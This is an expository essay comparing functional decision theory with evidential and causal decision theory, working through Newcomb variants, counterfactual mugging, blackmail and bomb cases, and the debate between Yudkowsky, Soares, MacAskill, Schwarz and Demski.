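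The agent still intervenes rather than conditioning on its choice, which breaks every correlation that doesn't run through the output, including the one between smoking and the lesion. Nothing about the lesion depends on what the agent's procedure concludes, so the agent assigns the same probability of cancer to both options and smokes, as it would under CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a major advantage that an agent following one rule both takes one box and smokes.

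When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it supposes that its decision procedure gave a different answer, in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen that answer and left the million out. So the agent has no reason to change its mind and take both, even though it knows it will take one box and is therefore nearly certain that the million is there. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to believe that anything it does affects the past.

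FDT also gives stable advice to the man who met Death in Damascus. Death's book depends on a prediction of the man's procedure, so with the camel, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 10, and he stays. EDT gives the same advice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's variant, Death predicts perfectly, but the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escape. A CDT agent that has settled at about even odds between the cities won't buy the coin, because it treats Death's location as independent of its own and so values going to either city as if it already had an even chance of escape. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational, though many supporters of CDT would deny that it is a mistake.

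### A million in plain sight

FDT and EDT recommend different choices when the agent can see what is in the box. In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, which Gary Drescher described in 2006, the agent sees that both boxes are full. The predictor put the million in the second box if and only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

Taking both boxes now pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. An EDT agent that can see the million takes both, as a CDT agent does. An FDT agent takes one. It compares two ways of responding to a full box, and would take the $1,000 in either case if the other box were empty:

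- If it would take one box on seeing the million, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- If it would take both, it can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The agent uses these figures even while looking at the million. It learns from seeing the million that it is choosing its response to a full box, but it doesn't hold the million fixed when it supposes a different response.

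Boutilier didn't discuss this case, but his definitions give the opposite answer, as they did for an agent that only believed the million was there. When the box was opaque, an agent could conclude that it should one-box by keeping the correlation between its choice and the million. When the box is transparent, it would also have to set aside the fact that the million is there. Boutilier's robot set aside the low thermostat setting because it could turn the thermostat up, whereas an FDT agent sets aside the million's presence, which none of its acts can change, because that presence depends on a prediction of the agent's procedure.

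Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many people already accept this reasoning in a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether they are lying. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, so agents using EDT or CDT wouldn't pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. Many people think the passenger should pay but would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although the two problems have the same structure. Gratitude could explain the difference, since the passenger owes the driver their life. To test the decision theories, we would have to imagine a passenger who cares only about their own survival and money.

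The transparent problem needs careful wording, because a predictor that forecasts only whether the agent will take one box will always be wrong about an agent that takes one box only when the million is missing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's *decision rule*, or *policy*, which specifies what it would do after each possible observation.

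### Paying after a lost coin toss

An agent that takes only one transparent box still leaves with a million dollars. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov described a case where following the best policy only loses the agent money. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and paying will have no effect except to lose the agent $100.

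| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents using EDT or CDT refuse to pay, while agents using *updateless decision theory* (UDT) pay. Under UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and then follows that policy.

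The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy. If it is right with probability r about either kind of agent, the paying policy is worth $5,000r − $50 and the refusing policy is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

A CDT agent that heard about the offer before the toss would like to be someone who pays. But like Professor Procrastinate, it knows that it wouldn't follow through when the time came, so it would spend money on a way to bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses policies doesn't need to bind itself. They add that such an agent can always imitate one that updates on its observations, because "do whatever looks best after each observation" is itself a policy, but the reverse isn't always possible. This shows that choosing a policy is at least as good, judged by the agent's original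 probabilities. A critic will ask why the agent should still use those probabilities after the coin has landed.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent card game in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating what he believes. Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Bob understands how Alice thinks. If she draws the low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws the high card, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. The better policy therefore requires her to hide a low card, although showing it would save her 25 cents.

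An agent that chooses a policy can still act on what it learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill discussed someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argued that if the agent's original probabilities set the standard, this person should still choose avocado. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replied that the best policy by those probabilities was to eat whichever sandwich one turned out to prefer.

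Demski's reply also covers the robot in the office, whose best policy is to bring tea if it rains and coffee if it doesn't. The robot can choose its response to each kind of weather separately, because what it would do on a dry day doesn't affect what happens on a wet one. In the coin toss, the agent's response to tails determines what it gets on heads, so choosing each response separately loses money on average.

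### Two choices that FDT combines

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to separate the two ways in which FDT differs from CDT. These graphs give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to its act, and another from the rule to the mechanism of the prediction.

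Let D be the agent's act, R its decision rule, O what it has observed, and U its utility. The three theories maximise these quantities:

- E(U | D, O) for EDT
- E(U | do(D), O) for CDT
- E(U | do(R)) for FDT

An agent therefore has to choose whether to condition or intervene, and whether to evaluate acts after its observations or rules before them. MacDermott and colleagues call theories that evaluate rules before observations *updateless*. An agent that intervenes also has to choose whether its network shows only physical causes or includes logical connections, such as the one between two calculators. These choices give six theories.

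| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | don't cooperate |
| FDT that updates | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | don't cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An agent can thus take one box in both of Newcomb's problems while using ordinary physical causation, if it evaluates rules instead of acts. Logical connections matter in the twin case, where the two prisoners run the same program but a physical change to one copy wouldn't change the other. An updateless CDT agent therefore doesn't cooperate. An FDT agent does, because it supposes that the program gives a different answer everywhere it runs.

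Evaluating rules also helps EDT when the honest researcher asks a share-trading system for $100 million. Systems that would refuse lose far less on average, so an updateless EDT system refuses. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

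A supporter of CDT can accept the whole table and still take both boxes, because the best act after the prediction may not be the one required by the rule that was best to have before it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had committed to it. They object that, under CDT, agents should stop using CDT for future predictions but keep using it for predictions already made. Some supporters of CDT accept this. They think an agent can rationally want a disposition and yet, if it lacks that disposition, have no reason to act as if it had it.

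### Supposing that a procedure gave a different answer

Logic determines what a procedure outputs for a given input. If an agent's procedure leads it to take one box, then supposing that the procedure leads it to take both means supposing something logically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

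Schwarz explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the gap is hard to fill. Mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent could try to block such inferences while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, but then its degrees of belief would no longer obey the laws of probability. It would also need to know what else to hold fixed, for example whether the procedure would still give the same answer about blackmail if it gave a different answer about the boxes.

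Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output. But the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has worked out what its procedure recommends must still suppose that it recommends something else. Demski agreed that this difficulty is serious. He thought supporters of the other theories would eventually face it too, because an agent that is a computer program might be able to prove what it will do.

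MacDermott and colleagues raise a practical version of the problem. Experimenters could in principle learn a rule's physical effects by randomly assigning rules to agents, but nobody yet knows what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical change.

Agents may be able to avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz suggested that an agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that are unsure of their own policies and condition on their acts, treating their choices as evidence about how similar agents will choose. The paper claims that this captures some of the central ideas of FDT. However, this approach is a form of EDT that evaluates acts, so such an agent would presumably pay the honest researcher. The coin toss is easier, because "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" are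 both policies that an agent could have.

### What counts as the same procedure

An FDT agent also has to know where its procedure is running. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing on both calculators, the foreign one works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the result. If the sign means the opposite on the foreign one, both do the same calculation. MacAskill argued that the physical facts don't settle which description is right. If so, they also don't settle whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure, or whether the agent should take one box.

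Demski replied that he has other reasons to need facts about which computations are taking place. For instance, he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on them. Anyone who shares this view of the mind has to solve MacAskill's problem anyway, but Demski's reply gives those who reject it no reason to think the problem has a solution.

Many predictors could forecast the agent's choice without running anything like its decision procedure. MacAskill gave the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is only a correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. Demski was willing to accept this result for weak predictors. MacAskill thought it undermined the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecasts.

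He also objected that FDT's advice could switch abruptly. Suppose a physical condition gives people a tendency to take one box and also mechanically puts money in the box. An FDT agent would take both boxes, as it would smoke in the lesion case. Now suppose somebody looks at the condition, infers what the agent will do, and fills the box accordingly. The agent should presumably now take one box, and in many intermediate cases the observer only partly understands what they are doing. Demski answered that every theory has thresholds at which a slight change alters the best choice. That is true, but the options are almost equally good near an ordinary threshold, whereas here a small change in how a forecast comes about could be worth nearly a million dollars. Demski could reply that the dependence might weaken gradually, but we would need a worked-out account of it to tell whether it does.

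*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, turns the same idea into a challenge. It arranges four problems in a series, from a lesion that affects the desire to smoke, through a lesion that affects the smoker's decision rule, to the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who smokes in the first and takes one box in the last has to say at which problem the reasoning changes. The paper argues that an FDT agent should still smoke in the second problem, because it doesn't matter to the smoker what other people with the same decision rule do.

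### Acts the agent knows are worse

Even if supporters of FDT solved these problems, some of its advice would remain hard to accept. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal an agent's secret unless it pays her $1,000. Exposure would cost the agent $1,000,000. She tries this only on people she expects to pay. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat. Schwarz called such advice "insane". Nothing the agent does at that point can change the fact that it was threatened.

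MacAskill's example is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later bargain.

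An agent with a policy of taking Right always loses $100, while one with a policy of taking Left loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. By this reasoning, the agent should take Left even when it contains the bomb. MacAskill thought that if an agent knows exactly what each act will bring about, any acceptable theory should tell it to choose the act with the better result.

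Demski compared the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. But a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, whereas the agent hasn't yet touched the bomb and can still save its life for $100. The comparison therefore supports adopting the policy beforehand, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to carry out the policy in the one case where doing so is fatal.

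Another reply is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person, and choosing Left might keep the bomb out of the real box. This makes Left reasonable for an agent that cares about the real person as much as about itself. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that a selfish agent should still take Right, because if it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference to it. The reply also doesn't apply if the predictor used a simpler method than simulation.

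Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get better results, since they rarely receive blackmail letters or see bombs. Schwarz answered that among people who do receive the letter, those who pay are better off. He also described a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse overall. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father faced the same choice and probably used FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They could exclude this case because its outcome also depends on the father. But they have no precise definition of fairness, and a supporter of CDT could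 exclude Newcomb's problem because its outcome also depends on the predictor.

MacAskill suggested using CDT to assess both acts and agents. The best kind of person to be may then be someone who never gives in to blackmail, even though giving in would be the best act once the blackmail letter had arrived. Schwarz added that an engineer could get much the same behaviour by building a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer.

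Two essays from 2026 discuss whether the two sides are answering the same question. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A reader replied that this settles the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* calls the debate an impasse and suggests that FDT and similar theories are meant to do something different from academic decision theory.

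The question about programming matters more for artificial agents than for people because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, others can copy or inspect an artificial agent's code. An engineer who expects this has a good reason to compare policies. But MacAskill warned that the best procedure to build into an agent would depend on its surroundings and computing power, and would be much messier than EDT, CDT or FDT.
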